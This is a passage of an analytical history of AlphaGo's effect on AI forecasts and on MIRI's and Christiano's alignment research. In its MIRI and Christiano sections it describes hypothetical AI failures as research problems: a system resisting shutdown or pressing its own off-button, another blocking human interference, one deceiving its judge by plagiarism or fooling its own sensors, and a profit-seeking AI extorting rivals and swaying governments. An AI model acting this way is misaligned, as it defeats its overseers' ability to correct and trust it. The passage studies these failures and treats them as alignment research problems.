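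David Levy, the chess master whose survey Muehlhauser had used, was more pessimistic than Coulom. He wrote in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling people Go programs would need until about 2035 to reach world-champion level. He had earlier predicted, correctly, that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. Informed estimates made before AlphaGo ranged from under five years to about twenty. Ten years, which was also Bostrom's figure, was a fair middle value but not a consensus.

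### How large the lead was

Elo ratings offer a way to check the claim against measured progress. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 230 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.575)) = 1 / 1.266 = 0.79. Silver and colleagues use this gap as a yardstick because it is roughly one amateur rank, or dan, on the KGS server. The formula also works in reverse, so that a player who wins a fraction p of games has a lead of

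d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

AlphaGo running on many machines won 77% of its games against AlphaGo on one machine. That is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.77 / 0.23), or about 210 Elo points, a little under one dan.

AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs is harder to measure because it hardly ever lost to them. On one machine it won 494 games out of 495, which implies a lead of about 1,080 points. A single further loss would have cut that to about 960, and some of the opponents were much weaker than Crazy Stone. The handicap games are more informative. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four free moves at the start of each game and still won 77%, so it was about 210 points stronger even after the handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which is based on public games between programs and people, counts four free moves as three and a half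 ranks. With 230 points to a rank, AlphaGo's total lead on one machine was roughly

3.5 × 230 + 210 = 1,015 points

or 4.4 ranks. On many machines it was about 1,225 points, or 5.3 ranks.

How many years of progress this represents depends on which trend one extends. At the rate Bostrom gave, one dan a year, AlphaGo was four to five years ahead. The rate is slower over a longer period. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played at about 6 kyu, eleven ranks below the 6 dan that Zen reached in 2012. That is about 0.7 ranks a year, which puts AlphaGo six or seven years ahead. Progress then slowed, and an experimental version of Zen reached 7 dan only in January 2016. Someone who extended the trend from those last few years alone could have defended the ten-year claim, or an even longer one.

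On this view, Yamashita was partly lucky, because the trend he extended weakened after 2011 and AlphaGo made up the shortfall in one step. The data are also rough, since the human players' grades come from rating systems that differ considerably. At one event in November 2014, according to computer-go.info, the programs ran on two-core laptops.

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, has tested chess progress more formally for discontinuities, measuring each by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. *Historic trends in chess AI* found none of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and a notable one of four years in 2008. No similar test of Go ratings by the group has been found. It has published only the dates at which Go programs passed various human levels, which show that they were better than beginners by 1987 and better than everyone in 2017.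 On the rough figures above, AlphaGo's jump was at least as large as the 2008 discontinuity in chess.

### Hardware, data and effort

Brundage asked how much of AlphaGo's lead came from better methods and how much from larger computers, more data and more people. He could find no other Go program running on more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Crazy Stone used no graphics processors at all. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. Additional hardware alone raised its rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. By the Elo formula, a lead of 800 points would give the largest version an expected score of 99% against the smallest.

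AlphaGo's team was also unusually large. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on it, while one or two people at Facebook had built darkfmcts3, which also used neural networks. It had gained two or three dan in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. Brundage argued that if we expect a large team of experts to make progress on a problem, we should be somewhat less impressed when it does. He would have drawn a stronger conclusion if DeepMind had simply applied DQN to Go and got the same result.

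He judged that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported performance. He thought it unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend that accounted for hardware, data and effort, since hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

The hardware adjustment is less decisive than it first appears. Spreading AlphaGo over many machines added only about 210 points to a lead of more than 1,200, so most of the lead was there on one well-equipped machine. Crazy Stone could not have closed the gap just by adding graphics processors, because it had no large networks to run on them. Similarly, between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs until a new form of tree search let them use the extra power. AlphaGo's methods needed a lot of hardware, and the hardware would have been of little use without those methods, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

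Brundage still considered AlphaGo a sign that deep reinforcement learning keeps improving with more computing power and data. That is a reason to take large trained networks more seriously as a route to AGI, even for someone who found the date of the win unsurprising. But he cautioned that researchers had so far found general methods for building narrow systems, and that a system that carries over what it learns from one task to another had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment".

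Brundage also made a forecast before the match. DeepMind had measured how AlphaGo's rating rose with more graphics processors when it had two seconds per move. He extended that trend to the equivalent of about five minutes per move and got a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level, before allowing for any improvements to the program. He thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, though he gave no probabilities. He also wrote that a win should increase people's confidence that deep reinforcement learning scales, and that a loss might suggest some aspects of cognition were less suited to it.

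### The forecasts and Yudkowsky's bet

Many forecasters expected Lee to lose. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and users of Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February, so they already reflected Fan Hui's defeat.

Forecasts before DeepMind's announcement were lower. LessWrong users who later looked up an earlier Metaculus question, which covered only 2016, believed its forecast had been about 20%. Even that was much more optimistic than Coulom's guess, since a 20% chance every year would give a total chance of 49% after three years and 59% after four.

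In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had not disagreed. When a LessWrong user pointed out the 65% figure, Yudkowsky replied that the two sites were open to everyone and that he had meant only superforecasters. He linked to a comment by one of them, but nobody in the thread produced a combined forecast for the group. The 20% is therefore a recollection, though it may be accurate for the people he had in mind.

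The user who raised the discrepancy thought it weakened Yudkowsky's argument, which relied on AlphaGo having been a surprise. Another replied that forecasters had still changed their minds sharply, but in January instead of March. The second user was right about the timing. The January announcement that a program had beaten Fan was the larger surprise, and people should have learned more from it than from Lee's defeat, which was only mildly surprising to someone who already thought it 65% likely.

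In his October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He did not say how much he lost, at what odds or to whom. In 2021 he said that he had bet "with" the superforecasters on AlphaGo and changed his mind afterwards, and that he had staked his own money and advised others to do the same. This suggests he backed Lee in March 2016, though he did not say so outright.

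If he did, he bet on Lee within weeks of calling AlphaGo a sign that AGI might be near. The bet and the warning are consistent, because a program can be alarmingly good and still lose to a champion. The bet is also some evidence that AlphaGo's progress really surprised him. But without the odds, nobody can tell how confident he was or how far he should have changed his mind.

### What researchers expected after the match

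Evans of FHI and Grace of AI Impacts helped to run a survey of machine-learning researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, after Lee's defeat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 people, 21% of those contacted, who had published at two leading conferences in 2015.

AlphaGo did not obviously shorten the surveyed researchers' timelines. Respondents who were asked to name a year gave a median of about 40 years for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, which is later than the medians of 2040 to 2050 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes this as surprising in view of recent progress, but less so because the new survey set a higher bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two surveys also had different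 respondents, so the later date does not mean that anyone had lengthened their timeline. Most of the researchers had noticed the field speeding up, with 67% saying progress had been faster in the second half of their career and only 10% saying the first.

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks. A program had already beaten Lee, so the Go question was about doing so with only as much practice as a human gets. Respondents were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

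For each task, some respondents named the year by which it would have a given chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Task | Median years to an even chance (asked for years) | Median chance within 10 years (asked for chances) | Years to an even chance (combined) |
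|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | 8.8 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | 40% | 6.6 |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after 10 minutes | 10 | 25% | 12.4 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 5 | 70% | 6 |

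The answers about Go depended heavily on the question's wording. One group gave the task a 50% chance within eight and a half years, while the other gave it a 10% chance within ten. The combined figure of 17.6 years averages these very different answers, from only 42 people. Still, the researchers clearly thought that learning Go from a human amount of experience was much harder than what AlphaGo had just done.

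The Atari task may have come early. By April 2020 DeepMind had announced Agent57, a program that beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, judged it more likely than not that the survey's Atari task was feasible by then. The median respondent had given the task a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and 50% by 2026.

Grace thought 57 games could probably stand for "all Atari games", though the console had hundreds, because the benchmark's designers had picked 50 of them at random from a longer list. The human testers were probably not top players, since high scores posted online for some of the games were better than theirs. Only 19 people had answered the question that produced the 10% figure, and Grace advised waiting for more results before concluding much. Some early arrivals are also to be expected, since even if forecasters were perfectly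 calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would become feasible by the date they had given a 10% chance.

Levermore (2023) later scored the whole list and counted the Atari and Go tasks as still unmet in February 2023. The vague wording of "all Atari games" may explain why he and Grace disagreed. He judged that ten tasks had been achieved, while the forecasts implied about nine. Progress had been faster than expected in text and programming and slower in games and robotics, though Grace's reading of the Atari task would remove one example of slow progress in games. Levermore also found that the forecasts would have been less accurate if the time to every forecast date had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

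He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. His results give little support to the idea that AI researchers consistently predicted slower progress than occurred, even if they did so for Atari.

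### The argument over jumps in 2021

In late 2021, MIRI published a series of conversations about whether AI would advance gradually or in jumps. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a jump that had surprised good forecasters. Christiano generally thought that jumps become less likely as a field becomes more crowded. He would be surprised by a giant leap on a problem where many people were making slow, steady progress, and he thought many people would usually be working on a problem if it was worth a lot of money.

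Go fits that account well. Before DeepMind, small teams with modest computers had made most of the progress, and little money depended on the result. A jump was likely once someone put in far more effort. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a set of personal research notes, asks whether Go performance would still have jumped if there had been an economic incentive to improve the programs. If not, AlphaGo reveals little about a field where rich companies already compete.

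On 3 and 4 November, Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views on a newer case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Its average score, measured relative to human players, was nearly three times the previous record for that amount of play. Yudkowsky thought that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. By one estimate, an efficient version of MuZero, the earlier DeepMind system that EfficientZero built on, would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

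Christiano replied that a fourfold gain in a year was not shocking on a benchmark that had been improving quickly and had attracted little effort. A smaller academic group had already produced a better method than MuZero for learning from so little play, and EfficientZero largely combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's tree search. He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard to improve on the same task and failed.

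Yudkowsky answered that the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected, since a field can look unimportant until shortly before it becomes decisive and then advance suddenly. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than even language models had in 2021. He said that a major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would be evidence against his view.

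Both could therefore agree that progress in Go had jumped and still disagree about AGI. Christiano's account persuasively explains why AlphaGo was possible, but it would have helped forecasters only if they had known how much effort DeepMind was making. Bowling and the specialists Champandard described had allowed for something like this. People who judged progress by the results of Zen and Crazy Stone had little warning until January 2016.

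## How MIRI changed its research plan and its timelines, 2016 to 2017

Yudkowsky spoke only for himself in his January 2016 warning. Over the next fifteen months, MIRI changed its published research plan and then its timelines.

### The agent foundations programme

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They proposed to study the problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether people built it in ten years or in a hundred. They looked for problems that few other researchers were studying and that someone could make progress on immediately. The problems also had to matter more for making AI safe than for making it capable, and had to be ones that people couldn't safely leave for an AI to solve.

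Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess in 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, while no move follows necessarily from a chess position. Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to follow every possible move and reply to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. No computer can do this, but a programmer who understands the ideal knows what a practical chess program should approximate.

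Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, was the nearest available account of ideal reasoning, but it sits outside its world and only exchanges data with that world. A real AI would run on a computer inside the world it was reasoning about, and nobody could say exactly what ideal reasoning meant for such an agent. Standard probability theory also assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whereas a real reasoner may be unsure whether some large number is prime.

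Part of the programme dealt with human error. One small problem was to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to prevent or cause the button press. In an invented example, an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. It does better if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers raise the value of being shut down to 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, but the value it expects from its task will change with circumstances, so no fixed number works for long. Armstrong of FHI had a technique for making an agent indifferent, but Soares and Fallenstein considered it only a partial solution.

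Soares and Fallenstein were agnostic about what AGI would look like, but they expected their work to apply to any architecture. The button problem, for example, arises for any system that pursues a goal effectively, whether programmers wrote its reasoning by hand or trained the system on Atari games. They accepted that people might reach superintelligence without a theoretical understanding of their methods, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then make the result safe.

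AlphaGo only partly fits the chess analogy. Its search descends from Shannon's game tree, but nobody derived its method of evaluating positions from a theory of Go.

During the match with Lee, the LessWrong user cousin_it asked whether Yudkowsky had been wrong to bet against neural networks, and whether MIRI should rethink its research. Yudkowsky could defend himself on the first question, because in 2008 he had complained that networks were opaque and unsafe, not that they could never become intelligent. The second question was harder to answer, because a theory of ideal reasoning may be true of every advanced AI and still be of little use to people who train a network and can't choose how it reasons.

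### A programme for machine learning

On 4 May 2016, seven weeks after the match ended, MIRI announced a second research programme, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend. Jessica Taylor, who led the programme, said that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch would spend most of their time on it for at least the next year. The other half of MIRI's team would continue with agent foundations. MIRI's general agenda made no assumption about whether AGI would resemble present-day machine learning, and the new programme was meant to work out what people should do if it does.

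That July, MIRI released *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues described eight research areas. For each area, the table gives an example of the kind of failure the research was meant to prevent. The examples come from the paper, the announcement and Taylor's talks.

| Research area | Example of the failure |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier learns to recognise tanks from misleading photographs and does not notice that it is guessing |
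| Robust human imitation | A system trained to draw like a person hides inhuman details that its checker misses |
| Informed oversight | A system rewarded for good stories plagiarises one, and the person judging it can't tell |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A system told to put a strawberry in a room tricks its own sensors into detecting one |
| Conservative concepts | A system that has studied 100 burritos makes tiny ones, because they are cheaper |
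| Impact measures | A system building a house tears down the neighbours' houses for materials |
| Mild optimization | A system prevents people from interfering, to make an almost certain success slightly more certain |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system resists being shut down because it could not then finish its task |

In the tank example, all the training photographs with tanks show cloudy days and all those without tanks show sunny days, so a network can get a perfect score by detecting clouds. Taylor and her colleagues wanted a system that would recognise this gap in its training data and ask a person about it.

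One existing approach, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, treats this as a game. The learner has a list of rules, one of which is correct. For each new input, it either gives an answer or marks the case as ambiguous, in which case it is shown the right label. It loses if any answer is off by more than a set tolerance, and it should mark as few cases ambiguous as possible. It keeps every rule that fits the data so far and answers only when those rules agree.

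Suppose the learner starts with four rules for when a photograph contains a tank.

| Rule | Tank, cloudy (seen in training) | No tank, sunny (seen in training) | Tank, sunny (new) | No tank, cloudy (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are clouds | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| There is a tank shape | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| There are both | Yes | No | No | No |
| There is either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

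All four rules fit the training data. When the learner sees a tank in sunshine, the rules disagree, so it asks. The answer is yes, which eliminates "clouds" and "both". The remaining rules disagree about an empty field under cloud, so it asks again, and the answer eliminates "either". It has found the correct rule with two questions and no mistakes. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so with n rules and reliable answers it needs at most n − 1 questions.

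Taylor acknowledged two serious limits. The correct rule has to be on the list, and the method works only when the list is short or the rules are very simple. A deep network can represent far too many functions for anyone to eliminate them like this. She was trying to relax the first condition by assuming only that the system's initial beliefs Q were not too far from the best possible ones, P:

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k, for every rule f

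If k is 10, the system must give each rule at least a tenth of the probability P gives it. Early results suggested that a system could then perform fairly well and avoid catastrophic mistakes, at least in some simple settings.

Mild optimization is meant to keep an agent from pursuing its goal too hard. Taylor's example is a robot whose goal is to have a sandwich in a room. If it simply makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success, since someone might switch it off first. If it could also prevent all interference, it might raise this to 99.9999%. An agent that maximises its chance of success will choose the second plan, while a mild optimizer would stop looking once it had found a plan that was good enough. AlphaGo ignores its winning margin because it also maximises its chance of success, although this does no harm on a Go board.

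### How much AlphaGo had to do with it

The May announcement of the new programme does not mention AlphaGo, though the timing suggests that AlphaGo prompted it. Taylor attributed the programme to several years of progress in deep learning, which suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be "very powerful and general". The July paper cites the Go result and an Atari result, alongside work on captioning images and on learning visual concepts from one example.

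MIRI also had reasons for the programme that had nothing to do with new results. In its strategy post that August, MIRI (2016) said it hoped the programme would encourage machine-learning researchers to work on alignment. Soares had been considering alternative approaches in 2015, and MIRI had told donors it would try some once it had the money. Taylor credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas, and Christiano was already arguing for planning around existing methods. Three researchers are unlikely to have worked out eight problems from scratch in the seven weeks after Lee's defeat. AlphaGo may have influenced how much of its team MIRI committed, but the programme was mainly a response to deep learning as a whole.

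MIRI nonetheless publicly changed its plan on architecture, assigning half its researchers to the possibility that AGI would come from methods like those behind DQN and AlphaGo. Its way of working changed less. Its researchers still looked for theory and for strong guarantees, such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that summer by researchers at Google and elsewhere, proposed studying safety problems by experimenting on existing systems. In *New paper*, the post that accompanied the July paper, MIRI placed its own programme between that approach and agent foundations.

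In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a set of slides dated 6 August, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed three assumptions behind the work: that future AI might be substantially similar to present machine learning, that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and that it was useful to study AI that carries out limited tasks. In MIRI's written version of the talk, which has the same title, Taylor used stronger wording, saying AGI was "likely" to arrive in the next couple of decades. She added that she was not confident all three assumptions were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

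She also noted that someone who expected AGI much later could still work on the early scenarios because those were more urgent. Planning for AGI within 20 years is therefore weak evidence that the planner expects it by then. The following spring, MIRI's staff published a statement about probability, which is better evidence of when they expected AGI.

### The timeline statement of April 2017

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute announced that its senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was and now thought shorter timelines more likely than before. It gave four examples of recent evidence, and said the list was far from complete:

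- AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talented people.
- More researchers were taking general intelligence seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made AGI their stated goal.
- Groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- Successes like AlphaGo suggested that it was easier than people might have expected to outperform the best humans in fields like Go without new conceptual breakthroughs.

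The last of these is about how hard AGI is to build, while the others are about how much money and talent people would put into building it. The case is therefore better balanced than the one in Yudkowsky's January 2016 post, which relied on the technical result.

According to a footnote, AlphaGo impressed MIRI's staff because existing techniques "run into surprisingly few obstacles" when scaled up to a task as difficult as professional Go. They did not regard the program as a large conceptual advance, but it led them to lower their estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other fields.

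This was a change from 2013, when Muehlhauser wrote that AI probably needed fundamental mathematical insights. If each insight might take decades, needing fewer brings the expected date of AI closer. The argument depends on whether other fields resemble Go. MIRI's footnote describes Go as a task that relies heavily on recognising patterns, but does not mention the unlimited practice games and clear results that LessWrong users had pointed to.

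MIRI's researchers had not reached a consensus on timelines. As a group, they saw a "medium-to-high probability" that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035. On average, however, they gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher probability" than they had a year or two earlier.

MIRI published neither probability, so many figures would fit. The average might have risen from 10% to 20%, or from 35% to 50%. The first rise takes the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the second takes them from 7:13 to 1:1, a factor of about 1.9. In both cases, the researchers would have judged all the new evidence together to be about twice as likely if AGI was coming before 2035 as if it was not. AlphaGo was only part of that evidence, so its own effect would normally have been smaller.

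The starting point is also vague. "A year or two ago" could mean the spring of 2015, just after DQN appeared in *Nature*, or the spring of 2016, just after Lee lost. If it meant 2016, most of the researchers had already had time to react to AlphaGo, and the change came from thinking about it further or from later events. Despite these gaps, this is the clearest institutional update on timelines from these years. MIRI dated it, gave its direction and reasons, and said what it would do differently.

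The year 2035 is also close to the end of the 20-year period Taylor had assumed in August 2016. MIRI still gave a medium-to-high probability to that assumption being false, but it kept planning for the case where it was true.

Shorter timelines made MIRI care more about its relations with existing laboratories, because fewer new ones would have time to appear. MIRI also thought AGI was more likely to resemble current machine learning if it arrived sooner, because researchers would have less time to invent something different. It therefore gave that kind of AGI more weight in its research priorities.

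### Research that MIRI kept private

In the same post, MIRI announced that it would spend 2017 exploring some new directions in safety research and would keep this work private until at least late in the year. Its staff were unsure whether the results might also help people build AGI. If so, publishing them could bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment. Privacy would also save researchers from weighing the risks of every new result and from spending time writing for outsiders.

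The policy made sense if the research was good, but it prevented outsiders from checking the research's quality. MIRI kept publishing forecasts and scores for its other work. Soares rated progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based mainly on its most important result.

| Research area | Forecast for 2016 | Result in 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
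| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the machine-learning programme belonged to the last two areas. Only these two fell short of his forecast in 2016, and he expected only limited progress in them in 2017. The scores are one person's judgement of his own institute, the programme had existed for only eight months of 2016, and the 2017 forecasts cover only public work. Still, the older programme was clearly producing more results that MIRI valued. By then, Taylor herself was working with two colleagues on whether idealised predictors could give rise to agents with their own goals, a problem MIRI considered closest to naturalized induction.

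### What became of the machine-learning programme

By December 2017 MIRI no longer presented machine learning as half of its research. In its fundraising post that month, MIRI (2017) divided its work on agent foundations into four categories and placed most of the machine-learning agenda in one of them, "robust delegation", which covers handing tasks to another agent one can trust. MIRI spent about $1.9 million that year instead of the $2.1 to $2.5 million it had planned, which it attributed to higher turnover among research staff. In the post, it did not name anyone who had left or say whether departures had weakened the programme.

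The new exploratory research became the alternative to agent foundations. MIRI had hired its first two engineers for it and wanted to add about ten more research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. Soares (2018) finally outlined the work in *2018 Update*. One aim was to find entirely new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. He did not expect these foundations to compete with machine learning on speed or efficiency.

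Soares wrote that many people at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed" by how fast machine learning was progressing. He thought people could reach AGI through gradient descent without understanding what they were doing, just as evolution had produced human brains. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use birth control. He feared that an AGI might similarly end up with goals different from those it was trained for, and he expected any system built on the principles then in use to be too opaque to align.

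He therefore accepted that large trained networks might become AGI and concluded that somebody had to find a different way to build it. He had changed his mind about what was likely to happen, but hardly at all about what was safe. This also answers one reading of cousin_it's question. MIRI's main objection to neural networks had never been that they would fail, so success at Go did not persuade it to work with them for long.

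Soares traced this research to ideas that Fallenstein began exploring about three years earlier, so it started before AlphaGo beat Lee. He mentioned AlphaGo only as an example of a system that nobody needs to fear, because it reasons about a Go board rather than the world, and more computing power would not change that.

Outsiders could learn little more about the programme because MIRI had decided to keep new results private by default, according to its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018). In December 2020 Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Because the technical details stayed private, outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was bad or too difficult.

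Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, quoted that verdict in a 2024 strategy update. His summary of the institute's history goes from agent foundations to the research of 2017 to 2020 and omits the 2016 machine-learning programme. By the time of the update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time.

Bourgon also gave numerical estimates, which had been missing in 2017. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had already had short timelines, but that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, had made some of the staff even more pessimistic. MIRI had previously thought that AGI might well not exist by 2035, and the median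 estimate was now earlier than that. It is impossible to tell how much of that change came from AlphaGo.

### Taylor's criticism of short timelines

In a 2019 essay, Taylor argued that people in AI had systematic incentives to exaggerate how close AGI was. She began with an organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would make AGI arrive sooner. A colleague had told her this would make a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

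She did not name the organisation. MIRI's statement of April 2017 matches her description only in part. MIRI kept some research private to avoid speeding up AGI, but it still thought AGI might well not arrive by 2035, and it gave reasons that anyone could examine. Her criticism applies better to the figures MIRI withheld, because readers could not tell how much weight MIRI had given those reasons.

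Much of Taylor's case was about money. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received more than €1 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. In the 1980s some American computer scientists apparently overstated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build AI from logic programs, to win government funding. She added that the field treated its critics badly. Researchers shunned Dreyfus in the 1960s, and more recently they told the psychologist Gary Marcus not to criticise deep learning without offering something better.

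Taylor thought most of the distortion came from motivated reasoning, not conscious lying, and she did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away. She also said that someone well regarded in AI safety had discouraged her from discussing the technical arguments in public, in case doing so helped people build AGI.

Several readers thought she had described only half of the incentives. One said she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, and that many of the people who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, not for companies selling AI. Another answered that nonprofits also benefit from telling people a technology is dangerous, because it makes their advice more valuable. A third argued that AI researchers in general leaned towards long timelines, saying that many remembered funding slumps after earlier periods of hype and treated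 long timelines as the respectable view.

Taylor's examples show that such pressures exist, but they can't show which way they push forecasts overall, and even a biased forecaster may be right. Her argument is more useful as a warning about forecasters who won't reveal their evidence, since outsiders can then rely only on the forecaster's reputation and possible motives.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended secrecy by arguing that physicists who suspected in the 1930s that an atomic bomb was possible had good reason not to discuss it openly. The employee also argued that it can be rational to plan mostly for early timelines, a point Taylor had made in her 2016 talk. Another commenter replied that people should work out how likely each outcome is before deciding which to plan for, because otherwise the plan starts to influence the forecast.

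The most practical suggestion in the discussion was a compromise in which a forecaster with secret reasons could publish a full set of probabilities by date and say roughly what share of the case rested on arguments they would not reveal. This would give away very little about how to build AGI, and readers could later check the forecast against events.

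## Christiano's case for planning around existing methods

In 2016, MIRI devoted half of its researchers' time to the possibility that AGI would resemble existing machine learning. Paul Christiano, then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, thought that possibility should be the largest focus of alignment research as a whole. He joined OpenAI in 2017. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, reports that he eventually ran the team there that worked on aligning language models.

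### Prosaic AGI

In an essay of 19 November 2016, Christiano described "prosaic AGI", which can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network could plausibly reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking, and that simple additions such as memory and attention, with some form of reinforcement learning to train the whole system, might supply the rest.

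Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a score for what people want. Christiano's example was a company that runs itself and learns to maximise profit. While such a company is weak, its owners collect the profits and the law restrains it. A much more capable one might also extort its rivals and influence governments, and its owners would have no ready way to make it serve their interests instead of maximising profit. Developers could agree to hold their systems back, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. He thought humanity would probably get through this, but that the chance of a very bad outcome was unreasonably high.

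His case for starting work now follows from the definition. If AGI needs no new ideas, researchers can't expect a new idea to arrive with it and make alignment easier. They would still learn many details of the design, but he argued that these matter less than people think. Suppose that alignment requires a completely different approach for each possible design, and that the most likely design has a 40% chance of being the right one. Someone who works on that design today has a 40% chance of doing useful work, compared with 100% for someone who knows the right design. Knowing in advance therefore makes the work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as productive on average, though a researcher who guesses wrong may achieve very little.

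Christiano gave prosaic AGI only a "reasonable chance", by which he meant more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. He also thought an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. If the chance of AGI within 15 years were 20%, a figure invented here for illustration, the early case would contribute 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected value and the later case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value would come from the less likely case. This result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which he presented as a rough guess.

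Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could align prosaic AGI. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that no argument he had seen came close. If they were right, he wanted strong evidence soon, because people would then be unable to catch up on safety after building AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid disaster.

This was the strongest public statement about AGI's architecture from anyone in this circle, but it is less clearly a change of mind. Christiano wrote that prosaic AGI "now" seemed possible, which implies that it had once seemed less so, but he gave no earlier probability of his own. As evidence, he cited thirty years of learning algorithms doing surprisingly well with enough data and computing power, and he mentioned neither DQN nor AlphaGo. He had also published ALBA, a scheme for aligning such systems, before AlphaGo's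 match with Lee Sedol ended, and a LessWrong user linked to it during the match. The two DeepMind programs fit his argument very well, but there is no sign that either prompted it.

### Learning a reward from people

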